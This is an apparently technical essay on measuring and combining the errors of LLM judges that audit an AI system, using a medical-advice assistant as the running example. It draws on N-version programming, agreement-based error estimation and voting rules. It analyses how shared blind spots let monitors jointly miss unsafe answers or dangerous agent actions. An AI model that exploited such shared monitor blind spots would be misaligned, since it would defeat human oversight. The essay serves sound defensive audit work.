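Software engineers ran into shared errors decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority output is used. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

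The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from both universities often failed on the same inputs, so the overlap was not due to students at one university learning the same habits.

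The independence calculation assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every input, so the excess could come from difficult inputs, shared misconceptions or both. Knight and Leveson found examples of shared misconceptions. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements. They had originally concluded only that independence had failed for this one application, and that a multi-version system might be less reliable than theory predicts but could still be useful.

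*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. It used different combinations of agents, models and programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Many programs, across agents and in all three languages, used the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

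Majority votes among groups of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for 56% of individual failures. Voting did little to correct the shared mistake, and at least 5% of groups failed on 419 inputs, the highest count for any group.

Judges of an AI system can also share errors because they share a rubric. If the rubric is unclear about a borderline case, every judge may read it the same wrong way, and replacing a model won't fix that. Adding a different kind of check is more promising. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* treats independence between medical tests as tenable only if the tests rest on different biology. For the medical-advice assistant, a program that looks up doses in a drug database would probably share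 fewer errors with a language model than another language model would. The auditor still has to measure phi between the program and the language model, since both might fail on a drug under an unfamiliar name.

Proving that very reliable judges err independently takes an impractical number of labels. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software with extremely low failure rates. If two judges each miss 1% of unsafe answers and err independently, they would both miss 0.01% of them. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 30,000 unsafe answers with no joint misses to show at 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher.

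### A panel of nine language models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured phi for a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label.

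Phi averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Kohli converted the average into an effective number of judges with a formula from survey statistics, in which $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average phi:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.18$$

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and that verdict was wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors were independent, nine judges with these individual accuracies would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

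Judges' errors were correlated even when the judges came from different developers. The average phi was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average phi to 0.456.

The labels are popular choices rather than expert verdicts, which is one reason for caution. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. If the judges all choose a defensible reading that most people did not, this counts as a shared error. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the most ambiguous third, and on 22 of them fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label.

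Ambiguity explains only part of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67, which corresponds to an average phi of about 0.30. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which preserved difficulty as measured by that disagreement but broke any other link between the judges. The average phi fell to 0.060. The shuffling cannot account for items that are easy for people but hard for language models. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the labels do not depend on a crowd vote, the average phi was 0.44.

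The effective number of judges, $n_{\text{eff}}$, describes how much an average score varies. If each judge's errors have variance $v$, the average of $k$ judges' errors has variance $v\,(1+(k-1)\bar\phi)/k$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average phi for pairs of judges. $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. The average phi doesn't determine the error of a majority vote, which depends on how often more than half of the judges err on the same answer.

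*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of language models to check product data for online shops. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt had an average phi of 0.36, equivalent to about 2.6 effective judges, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel had a similar effective number of judges but gained almost nothing over its best member. An auditor should therefore test the accuracy of a panel's final verdict rather than reject the panel because its effective number is low.

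Family also mattered more in *SynthAVE* than in Kohli's study. Phi averaged 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, possibly because many judges within a family were the same model with different prompts.

The effective number settles after about 200 to 300 items in Kohli's data, but auditing rare misses safely takes more. His judges were wrong on about a third of items, so 200 items contained around 65 errors per judge. A judge that misses 10% of unsafe answers would have to grade about 650 unsafe answers to make as many errors.

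Using a published phi instead of measuring one saves labeling but leaves a wide range of possible results. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* assumes an error correlation of 0.6 for three judges from the GPT family, based on research outside medicine. Kohli's two GPT judges had a phi of 0.437 on his main task. The range of phi values in his panel would imply 49 to 128 joint misses a month for two judges of the medical-advice assistant. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend calculating the result across the correlation's whole possible range if no overlapping labels exist yet.

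### When a judge shares mistakes with the system it grades

A judge can also share errors with the system under test. If the assistant gives a wrong dose because it learned something false that the judge also learned, the judge will probably accept the answer. Phi between two judges doesn't measure this kind of shared error, which can occur even with a single judge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than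 the others. But one pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, which is hard to explain by plausible wrong options alone.

The overlap in errors was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Goel and colleagues likewise found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. If this trend has continued, auditors who choose the most accurate judges will tend to get judges whose errors overlap.

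Kim and colleagues used the strongest model from each company as a judge and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected. A judge that reads the reasoning behind an answer might do better than one that only compares final choices, so the size of the effect may differ in a real pipeline.

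Goel and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which nine judges read free-text answers from other models and decided whether each was right without seeing the correct answer. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors were more like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Excluding judges made by the system's own developer therefore does not remove the bias, since models from different companies can also be similar.

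Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against correct labels. An audit does this if its experts label outputs from the system under test, because the judge's measured miss rate then includes the errors that the judge and the system share.

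## What judges' agreement reveals without expert labels

Measuring shared errors takes expert labels, which are expensive. The monthly sample of live answers described earlier needed nearly 80 hours of expert time. Judges' verdicts cost less, and there are many more of them. The medical-advice assistant's three judges all grade the same 100,000 answers each month, producing 300,000 verdicts. A judge that often disagrees with the other two is probably wrong more often than they are, so one might try to estimate error rates from the verdicts alone.

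### The Dawid–Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method of this kind in 1979. In their model, every answer is either unsafe or acceptable, but nobody observes which. Judge $j$ has a miss rate $m_j$ and a false-alarm rate $a_j$. Once the true class of an answer is fixed, the judges err independently. With $y_j=1$ if judge $j$ flags the answer and 0 if it passes it, the probability of a pattern of verdicts is

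$$P(y_1,\dots,y_k)=\theta\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-m_j)^{y_j}\,m_j^{\,1-y_j}+(1-\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{k}a_j^{\,y_j}(1-a_j)^{1-y_j}$$

The usual method for fitting the model starts with a guess at the error rates and uses it to calculate how likely each answer is to be unsafe. It then re-estimates the error rates, counting an answer that is 70% likely to be unsafe as 0.7 of an unsafe answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

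Estimating judges' error rates without expert labels requires at least three judges. Their verdicts form eight possible patterns, whose shares must add up to one, so the data give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the prevalence, three miss rates and three false-alarm rates. With two judges, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers.

### From agreement rates to error rates

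The calculation is easiest to follow if each judge has the same error rate $p$ on unsafe and acceptable answers. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $q_{12}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. This rearranges to $2q_{12}-1=(1-2p_1)(1-2p_2)$. Combining the equations for all three pairs leaves only one unknown:

$$p_1=\frac12-\frac12\sqrt{\frac{(2q_{12}-1)(2q_{13}-1)}{2q_{23}-1}}$$

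Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The square root is then $\sqrt{0.48\times0.32/0.24}=0.8$, so judge 1's error rate is 10%. The same formula gives 20% for judge 2 and 30% for judge 3.

Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, used this formula to assess crowdworkers and added confidence intervals. In simulations with three workers and 400 tasks, estimates from the formula and from the Dawid–Skene method were each off by about 3.5 percentage points on average. Treating the majority answer as the truth gave an average error of 6.3 points.

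That version requires every worker to do every task. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) removes this requirement by calculating each agreement rate from the tasks that the two workers share. The three rates partly depend on the same tasks, so their errors are correlated, and the width of the interval depends on how many tasks all three workers did. If each pair of judges in the example shares 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for judge 1 is about 5% to 15% when all three graded the same 1,000, and about 3% to 17% when no answer went to all three. With expert labels for 1,000 answers, it would be about 8% to 12%.

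With more than three workers, the method forms several groups of three, each including the worker being assessed, and averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The formula becomes unstable when agreement is close to 50%, because its denominator approaches zero. In tests on real crowdworkers, the intervals were more reliable after the researchers removed people who disagreed with the majority on more than 40% of tasks.

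A single error rate per judge is of little use when failures are rare. If the errors of the medical-advice judges are independent, each pair agrees on 90.3% of answers, and the formula gives an error rate of 5.1%. Nearly all of these errors are false alarms, so the rate barely reflects how often the judges miss failures.

Separating the two rates requires the three-way pattern as well. Ameur and colleagues give the solution in terms of the covariance $c_{jk}$ between two judges' verdicts and the third central moment $T$, which is the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own flag rates. If errors are independent and $J_j=1-m_j-a_j$, then

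$$c_{jk}=\theta(1-\theta)J_jJ_k,\qquad T=\theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)J_1J_2J_3,\qquad \frac{T^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}=\frac{(1-2\theta)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

For the medical-advice judges, each covariance is 0.01416 and $T$ is 0.01156, so the last ratio is 47. Only a prevalence of 2% or 98% gives that ratio, and the positive sign of $T$ rules out 98% if every judge is better than chance. The covariances then give each $J_j$, and the flag rates give the miss rate of 10% and the false-alarm rate of 5%, all without expert labels.

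### What happens when judges share errors

Now suppose that none of the three judges can recognise one kind of drug interaction, which accounts for 100 of the 2,000 unsafe answers. Each judge still misses 10% overall, and its other errors are independent. The same calculation now gives a miss rate of 5.3% for each judge. The method can't distinguish the 100 answers that every judge passes from acceptable ones, so it counts them as acceptable. Shared false alarms also make the judges look better than they are, because the method counts an acceptable answer as unsafe when all three judges flag it.

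Both errors appear in real data. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, published the verdicts of three language models on whether 1,000 responses were toxic, together with expert-adjudicated labels. Solving the three-judge equations for these verdicts gives a toxic share of about 51%, but the true share was 65%. Here are the error rates:

| Judge | Miss rate, from expert labels | Miss rate, assuming independence | False-alarm rate, from expert labels | False-alarm rate, assuming independence |
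|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 3.4% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33.8% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude-2 | 65.5% | 57.1% | 13.7% | 10.6% |

The three models all missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, whereas independent judges with these miss rates would have jointly missed only 4.5%. An auditor could not have detected the problem from the verdicts, because the seven wrong estimates reproduce the eight pattern counts exactly. More judges would allow a test of fit, since five judges supply 31 numbers for 11 unknowns. But an auditor could still overlook a small group of unsafe answers that every judge passes, because every judge also passes many acceptable answers.

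These are older models, but Kohli's panel of nine showed that newer judges share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated grader. Its judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, as expected if they share errors.

Some departures from independence do little damage. Joglekar and colleagues found that crowdworkers' errors were correlated because they made more mistakes on hard tasks, but most of the confidence intervals were still accurate. On one dataset, some intervals were too narrow, and analysing easy and hard tasks separately corrected this. Separate analysis works when differences in difficulty show up as disagreement, but not for errors that everyone makes.

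### The limits of verdicts alone

If the judges' errors can depend on each other in any way at all, the verdicts reveal nothing about the prevalence. The proof by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer takes one line. Let $P(y)$ be the observed share of each pattern of verdicts, and suppose that unsafe and acceptable answers produce every pattern equally often. Then for any prevalence $\theta$ from 0 to 1,

$$\theta\,P(y)+(1-\theta)\,P(y)=P(y)$$

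The judges could agree because they all react to something unrelated to safety, such as length, so every prevalence fits the data perfectly. Adding judges or answers does not narrow the range of possible prevalences. A method whose 95% intervals stay valid under any dependence between judges must return the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

The auditor needs information from outside the verdicts about how much better than chance the judges are. Assuming only that unsafe answers draw at least as many flags as acceptable ones is not enough, because both kinds could still draw equally many.

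A minimum sensitivity and specificity are enough to give a range. If a judge flags a share $f$ of answers, and its miss rate is at most $m^+$ and its false-alarm rate at most $a^+$, then

$$\frac{f-a^+}{1-a^+}\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;\frac{f}{1-m^+}$$

The upper limit assumes every flag is correct and the judge misses as much as it could. The lower limit assumes the judge misses nothing and raises as many false alarms as it could. A negative lower limit counts as zero.

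In the toxicity data, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. Using its measured error rates as the maximums gives a range of

$$\frac{0.562-0.129}{0.871}=49.7\%\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{0.562}{0.795}=70.7\%$$

The range contains the true 65%. Allowing for sampling error in the measured rates widens it to between 46.8% and 74.4%. With several judges, the auditor calculates a range for each and keeps only where the ranges overlap. GPT-4's range lay inside the other two, so the other two judges did not narrow it. When the researchers counted the flags on each response but ignored which judge raised them, the range grew to between 34.8% and 73.1%. An auditor should therefore store each judge's verdict separately.

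These bounds are most useful when the auditor can justify an upper limit on a judge's error rates but not their exact values, such as when the labels come from an earlier version of the system. If GPT-4's measured error rates apply exactly, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a single estimate of 65.0%. Bounds are also much less informative for rare failures. If a medical-advice judge flags 6.7% of answers, misses at most 10% of failures and wrongly flags at most 5% of acceptable answers, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 7.4%.

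### Allowing for some dependence

An auditor can assume that the judges' dependence is limited, which is a weaker assumption than independence but stronger than assuming nothing. Ameur and colleagues do this with a dependence envelope, in which the auditor states how far the covariances and the third moment might differ from the values independence implies. The method then keeps every prevalence for which some set of judge accuracies matches the observed values within that margin.

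In one of their simulations, the true success rate was 0.525, and the estimate that assumed independence was 0.502. An envelope wide enough to allow for the simulated dependence gave a range of 0.413 to 0.597, and an envelope half as wide gave 0.457 to 0.547. That estimate's error of 2.3 percentage points may be tolerable when about half of all attempts succeed, but it is larger than the share of unsafe answers in the running example.

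The envelope is hard to choose. Ameur and colleagues could match it to the dependence between judges because they had created the data. The verdicts of three real judges do not reveal that dependence, so the envelope has to come from human labels, tests on altered items or a range fixed in advance. When none of these is available, they recommend reporting only the independence estimate and a curve showing how it changes with the assumed dependence.

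### Models of the dependence itself

Other researchers try to learn the dependence from the verdicts by assuming that it has a simple structure. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from the physics of magnetism. For each true class $z$, it gives every judge a tendency $h_j$ to flag and every pair of judges a coupling $W_{jk}$:

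$$P(y\mid z)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(z)}y_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(z)}\,y_j\,y_k\Bigr)$$

A positive coupling makes two judges more likely to flag the same answer. The model assumes that these pairwise couplings account for all the dependence between judges. In a simpler version, the couplings are the same for both classes.

The paper gives an example of how much dependence between judges can matter. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, and judge 2 usually differs from them. On one item, judges 2 and 3 vote yes and judge 1 votes no. A method that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes the judges err independently gives a 97% probability that yes is correct. The true probability is 4%, because this unusual split is 25 times more common when the correct answer is no.

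The researchers then tested the model on the verdicts of six language models, using human labels only to score the results:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model, separate couplings for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These are substantial gains in how often the combined verdict was right, but an audit needs accurate estimates of each judge's error rates, and the figures don't show whether the model produced them. The model also needs more judges than many pipelines have. With three judges, it has 13 unknowns and the verdicts supply only seven numbers. It takes at least five judges for the verdicts to supply as many numbers as there are unknowns.

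*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a few hidden factors influence many judges at once. One factor is the true quality of the answer, and the others are distractions such as length or style. It also assumes that there are few direct links between individual judges. One version of CARE treats the strongest shared factor as quality, so it will measure tone if the judges respond more strongly to a confident tone than to correct advice.

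CARE's results were good overall but uneven. It had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical scores. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8% compared with majority voting, but only about 9% compared with simple averaging on the same dataset. On five of the six classification and preference datasets, one of its two versions was the most accurate. But on SHP, a preference dataset, one version was right 69.5% of the time, majority voting 62.6%, and the other version 54.3%. The Dawid–Skene method also beat majority voting on some datasets but fell 15 points behind it on PKU-BETTER, another preference dataset, and only the human labels showed which method had worked on each dataset.

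Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest testing the fitted model on a small labelled set, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor. For rare failures, either set has to include answers that every judge passed, because the models' assumptions matter most for those answers.

### Using unlabelled verdicts in an audit

Even without expert labels, the judges' verdicts can help decide which answers experts should read. If the medical-advice judges err independently, exactly two of the three flag about 1,180 answers a month, and 41% of these are unsafe. One judge missed each unsafe answer in this group, so experts will find misses there far faster than among passed answers in general. The audit still needs a random sample of the answers on which all the judges agree, with recorded selection probabilities. A Dawid–Skene or Ising model can also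 supply the predicted probabilities $q_i$ for the estimator used on live outputs, because a random audit corrects for poor predictions.

Changes in agreement can give an early warning of drift. Suppose the assistant starts writing longer answers and two judges' miss rates each rise from 10% to 28%. If their errors are independent, their agreement falls from 90.3% to 89.9%, a drop large enough to detect in 100,000 answers. But a rise in both false-alarm rates from 5% to about 5.25% would cause the same drop, so the auditor needs new labels to find out what changed. If both judges begin to make the same new mistake, their agreement may not fall at all.

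An auditor can also use unlabelled verdicts to test how much a conclusion depends on the independence assumption. In the drug-interaction example, the method estimated about 1,900 unsafe answers and a miss rate of 5.3%. If the auditor assumes that all three judges passed another 100 unsafe answers, the miss rate becomes 10%, and with another 200 it becomes about 14%. If any plausible number of these extra misses would change the deployment decision, the next expert labels should go to answers that every judge passed.

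## From separate errors to system error

The number of unsafe answers that reach users depends on each judge's error rate, how much the judges' errors overlap, and the rule that combines their verdicts. The medical-advice assistant's three judges each miss 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable ones. The people who decide on deployment tolerate a system miss rate of up to 5%, or 100 of the 2,000 unsafe answers a month.

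Two judges are the easiest case. If the pipeline blocks an answer whenever either judge flags it, an unsafe answer gets through only when both miss it. With a phi of 0.4, close to the average in Kohli's panel of nine, both judges miss 4.6% of unsafe answers, as calculated earlier. The pair therefore meets the 5% limit with eight answers a month to spare. For three judges, pairwise correlations may not be enough to tell whether the pipeline meets its limit.

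### Majority vote

Under majority vote, an unsafe answer gets through when at least two of the three judges miss it. If their misses are independent, exactly two judges miss 2.7% of unsafe answers and all three miss 0.1%, so the system misses 2.8%, or 56 a month.

Now suppose that each pair of judges has a phi of 0.4 and so jointly misses a share $q$ of 4.6%. Let $t$ be the share that all three miss. Adding up the three pairs counts those answers three times, although each is only one system miss, so the calculation has to subtract them twice:

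$$m_{\text{majority}}=3q-2t=13.8\%-2t$$

The pairwise figures only limit $t$ to between 0 and 4.6%, because each pair also misses every answer that all three judges miss. The system miss rate can therefore be anywhere from 4.6% to 13.8%. Both extremes are possible when each judge misses exactly 10%, and at 13.8% the panel does worse than a single judge.

| Assumption about the three-way overlap | All three judges miss | Majority vote misses | Unsafe answers a month |
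|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible overlap | 4.60% | 4.6% | 92 |
| Beta-binomial model | 2.83% | 8.1% | 163 |
| No three-way correlation beyond the pairs | 1.18% | 11.4% | 229 |
| No answer that all three miss | 0% | 13.8% | 276 |

The beta-binomial model assumes that answers differ in difficulty. Each unsafe answer has its own probability $h$ that a judge misses it, and the judges err independently once $h$ is fixed. If $h$ follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.15 and 1.35, its mean is 10% and the correlation between any two judges' misses is 0.4. The share that all three miss is the average of $h^3$:

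$$t=\frac{0.15\times1.15\times2.15}{1.5\times2.5\times3.5}\approx2.83\%$$

The third row of the table follows a simplification common in research on juries, which faces the same problem. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, set every correlation among three or more votes to zero. They call this a modelling assumption, not "a statement of ignorance about higher-order terms". An auditor who used it here would assume that majority vote misses more than a single judge does.

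In *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Kaniovski (2008) calculates the whole range by linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values compatible with a set of constraints. In one of his examples, three jurors are each right 75% of the time and each pair of votes has a correlation of 0.2. The majority could then be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. He also constructs a family of vote distributions in which the correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. Linear programming also works for judges with unequal error rates, where the simple formula above does not apply.

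For the medical-advice judges, majority vote meets the 5% limit only if at least 4.4% of unsafe answers are missed by all three judges. The third judge would have to miss nearly every answer that the other two both miss. An auditor therefore has to count the answers that all three miss, or else assume the worst case, in which majority vote misses 13.8% of unsafe answers.

A majority can do worse than its best member in practice too. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested judges that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Among 560 actions that the judges should have blocked, three Claude models missed 59, 59 and 95. The pairs had 29, 43 and 49 misses in common, and all three models missed the same 26. These counts imply that a majority vote would have missed 29 + 43 + 49 − 2 × 26 = 69 actions, ten more than either of the two better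 judges. The pairwise counts alone would have been enough to reject majority vote. All three judges could have had at most 29 misses in common, so the vote must have missed at least 63 actions, which is still more than 59.

On some tasks, Kohli also found that a panel was less accurate than its best judge. The nine-judge panel was right on 77.7% of one set of sentence pairs, against 84.2% for the best judge, and on 92.7% of RewardBench, against 95.5%. Giving more accurate judges more weight changed neither panel figure. On the main task, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, because its errors overlapped strongly with those of other judges. Choosing the best single judge requires expert labels, which an auditor has, but that judge's score should come from labels not used to choose it.

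### Blocking on any flag

If one flag is enough to block an answer, the system misses only the share $t$ that all three judges miss. In the running example, $t$ is at most 4.6%. Adding a third judge can't increase the share that the first two both miss, so this rule meets the limit even in the worst case.

The drawback is false alarms. If these are independent across judges, at least one judge flags $1-0.95^3=14.3\%$ of acceptable answers, or about 14,000 a month. With the unsafe answers that the judges catch, this makes nearly 16,000 answers for reviewers to read, which would take about 800 hours at three minutes each.

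| Rule for three judges | Misses, independent | Misses, phi 0.4 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, phi 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag blocks | 0.1% | 0% to 4.6% | 14.3% | 8.6% to 10.7% |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 4.6% to 13.8% | 0.7% | 2.2% to 6.5% |
| Block only if all three flag | 27.1% | 16.2% to 20.8% | 0.01% | 0% to 2.2% |

When the judges' false alarms are correlated, the any-flag rule wrongly flags fewer acceptable answers, because the judges flag many of the same ones. Their false alarms can be more or less correlated than their misses, so an auditor should calculate each column from its own overlaps.

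*C2-Faith* (2026) tested three judges on reasoning with planted mistakes and found that few mistakes were missed by all three, so combining the judges might detect more than 98% of them. But one judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, also raised false alarms on 29.6% of unaltered reasoning, and a rule that acts on a flag from any judge would raise at least as many.

### Stages in sequence

Some pipelines run the judges one after another to save money. If the second judge sees only the answers the first passed, an unsafe answer must get past both, just as it must when any flag blocks an answer. The system miss rate is the first judge's miss rate times the second's miss rate on the answers the first missed. With a phi of 0.4, the second judge misses 4.6 / 10 = 46% of those answers, far above its usual 10%. A developer who multiplies the two usual rates will underestimate the system's misses by a factor of nearly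 five.

If the second judge instead rechecks only what the first has flagged, it can clear false alarms but also release unsafe answers. The two judges then miss

$$m_A+m_B-m_{AB}=10\%+10\%-4.6\%=15.4\%$$

No later stage of this kind can bring the miss rate below the first judge's 10%, so the pipeline can't meet the 5% limit.

Judges may also check for different errors. Suppose that 70% of unsafe answers contain a wrong dose and the other 30% fail to send an emergency patient to hospital. One judge checks only doses and misses 8% of the wrong ones, while another checks only for failures to send emergency patients to hospital and misses 15% of those failures. Neither judge can catch what the other misses, so the system misses 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% = 10.1% of unsafe answers.

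An error in an earlier component can also make every later judge fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, point out that duplicating the last stage of a system cannot correct an error that all the copies receive from an earlier stage. If the judges read a summary of the conversation and the summary omits the patient's kidney disease, all three may pass a dangerous dose.

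### Measuring the final verdict directly

The simplest way to find the system error is to run the whole pipeline on the audit set and compare its final verdicts with the expert labels. Suppose that the three judges grade 300 answers that experts have labelled unsafe, with these results:

| Number of judges that miss the answer | Unsafe answers | Any flag blocks | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
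| None | 243 | Blocked | Blocked |
| One | 33 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Two | 15 | Blocked | Missed |
| Three | 9 | Missed | Missed |

Majority vote misses 24 of the 300, or 8.0%, with a Wilson interval from 5.4% to 11.6%. The any-flag rule misses 9, or 3.0%, with an interval from 1.6% to 5.6%. The auditor doesn't need phi or a model of the three-way overlap, because the final verdicts already reflect every overlap. If the sample was uneven, the auditor applies the usual weights.

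These counts are enough to reject majority vote but not to approve the any-flag rule, because its interval extends above the 5% limit. If the measured rate stayed the same, the audit set would need about 460 unsafe answers to bring the upper end down to that limit. Applying the same procedure to the acceptable answers gives the system's false-alarm rate.

Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the hazard warnings for nine substances. The final list kept each warning that a majority of the models reported. From the models' separate failure rates, and assuming the models failed independently, the team estimated that the system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests. Their direct estimate from the final lists was 1.2% to 5.0%.

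The calculation overestimated the error here. For substances with several warnings, if the two weaker models failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but the vote failed only once in 70 runs. All of one model's failures came from a single substance, so their overlap with the other model's failures depended on very few cases. Assuming independence can evidently overestimate the system's error as well as underestimate it.

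### What the separate error rates are still good for

A direct measurement of error applies only to the pipeline that was tested. If the auditor also stores each judge's verdicts, they can use the same expert labels to check how other combinations of judges would have performed. If a judge is then replaced, the auditor has to run the replacement on the audit set, but needs new expert labels only if someone has used the existing ones to tune it.

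Yang's results show why an auditor should test the replacement inside the pipeline as well as by itself. One component was a set of fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of an action. Adding rules about cloud computing cut that component's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed.

The original rules were more useful. Yang added them to each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted how many of the group's misses they caught. When a referral to a human counted as a miss, the rules caught 86 in total, while adding the fourth judge instead caught 22. When referrals counted as catches, the totals were 31 and 21. One judge and the rules both missed 1.3% of the 560 actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. But the developers had already patched the rules on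 part of this data, and on a separate set the rules missed 52.9%. At that miss rate, the rules contribute little even if their errors are independent of the judge's.

Separate error rates also help locate a weak stage. If a pipeline misses 8% of unsafe answers, an auditor can't tell from that figure alone whether the judges passed them, a software fault lost their verdicts, or a reviewer released them. An auditor who records the verdict after every stage can count the misses at each one.

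Rare joint failures are harder to estimate. Suppose two judges each miss 2% of unsafe answers and the audit set of 300 contains no joint miss. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the joint miss rate. Calculating that rate from the separate rates gives 0.04% if phi is zero and 0.82% if it is 0.4. The calculation looks more precise only when the auditor assumes a low phi, which they can't confirm from the data. It still shows how much a claim of very high reliability depends on that assumption.

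### Common-cause models

Engineers who install several pumps or sensors in case one fails have long had to allow for events that disable them all, such as a flood or a faulty batch. The usual simple method is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from a cause that defeats every component at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For $k$ judges that each miss a share $m$ of unsafe answers, the share that all of them miss is

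$$\beta m+(1-\beta m)\,r^k,\qquad r=\frac{m-\beta m}{1-\beta m}$$

Here $r$ is the chance that a judge misses an answer when the shared cause is absent. The medical-advice judges have a miss rate of 10% and a phi of 0.4, which correspond to a $\beta$ of 0.43 and an $r$ of 6%. This model predicts that all three judges together miss 4.3% of unsafe answers and that majority vote misses 5.2%. The beta-binomial model gave 8.1% for majority vote from the same pairwise figures.

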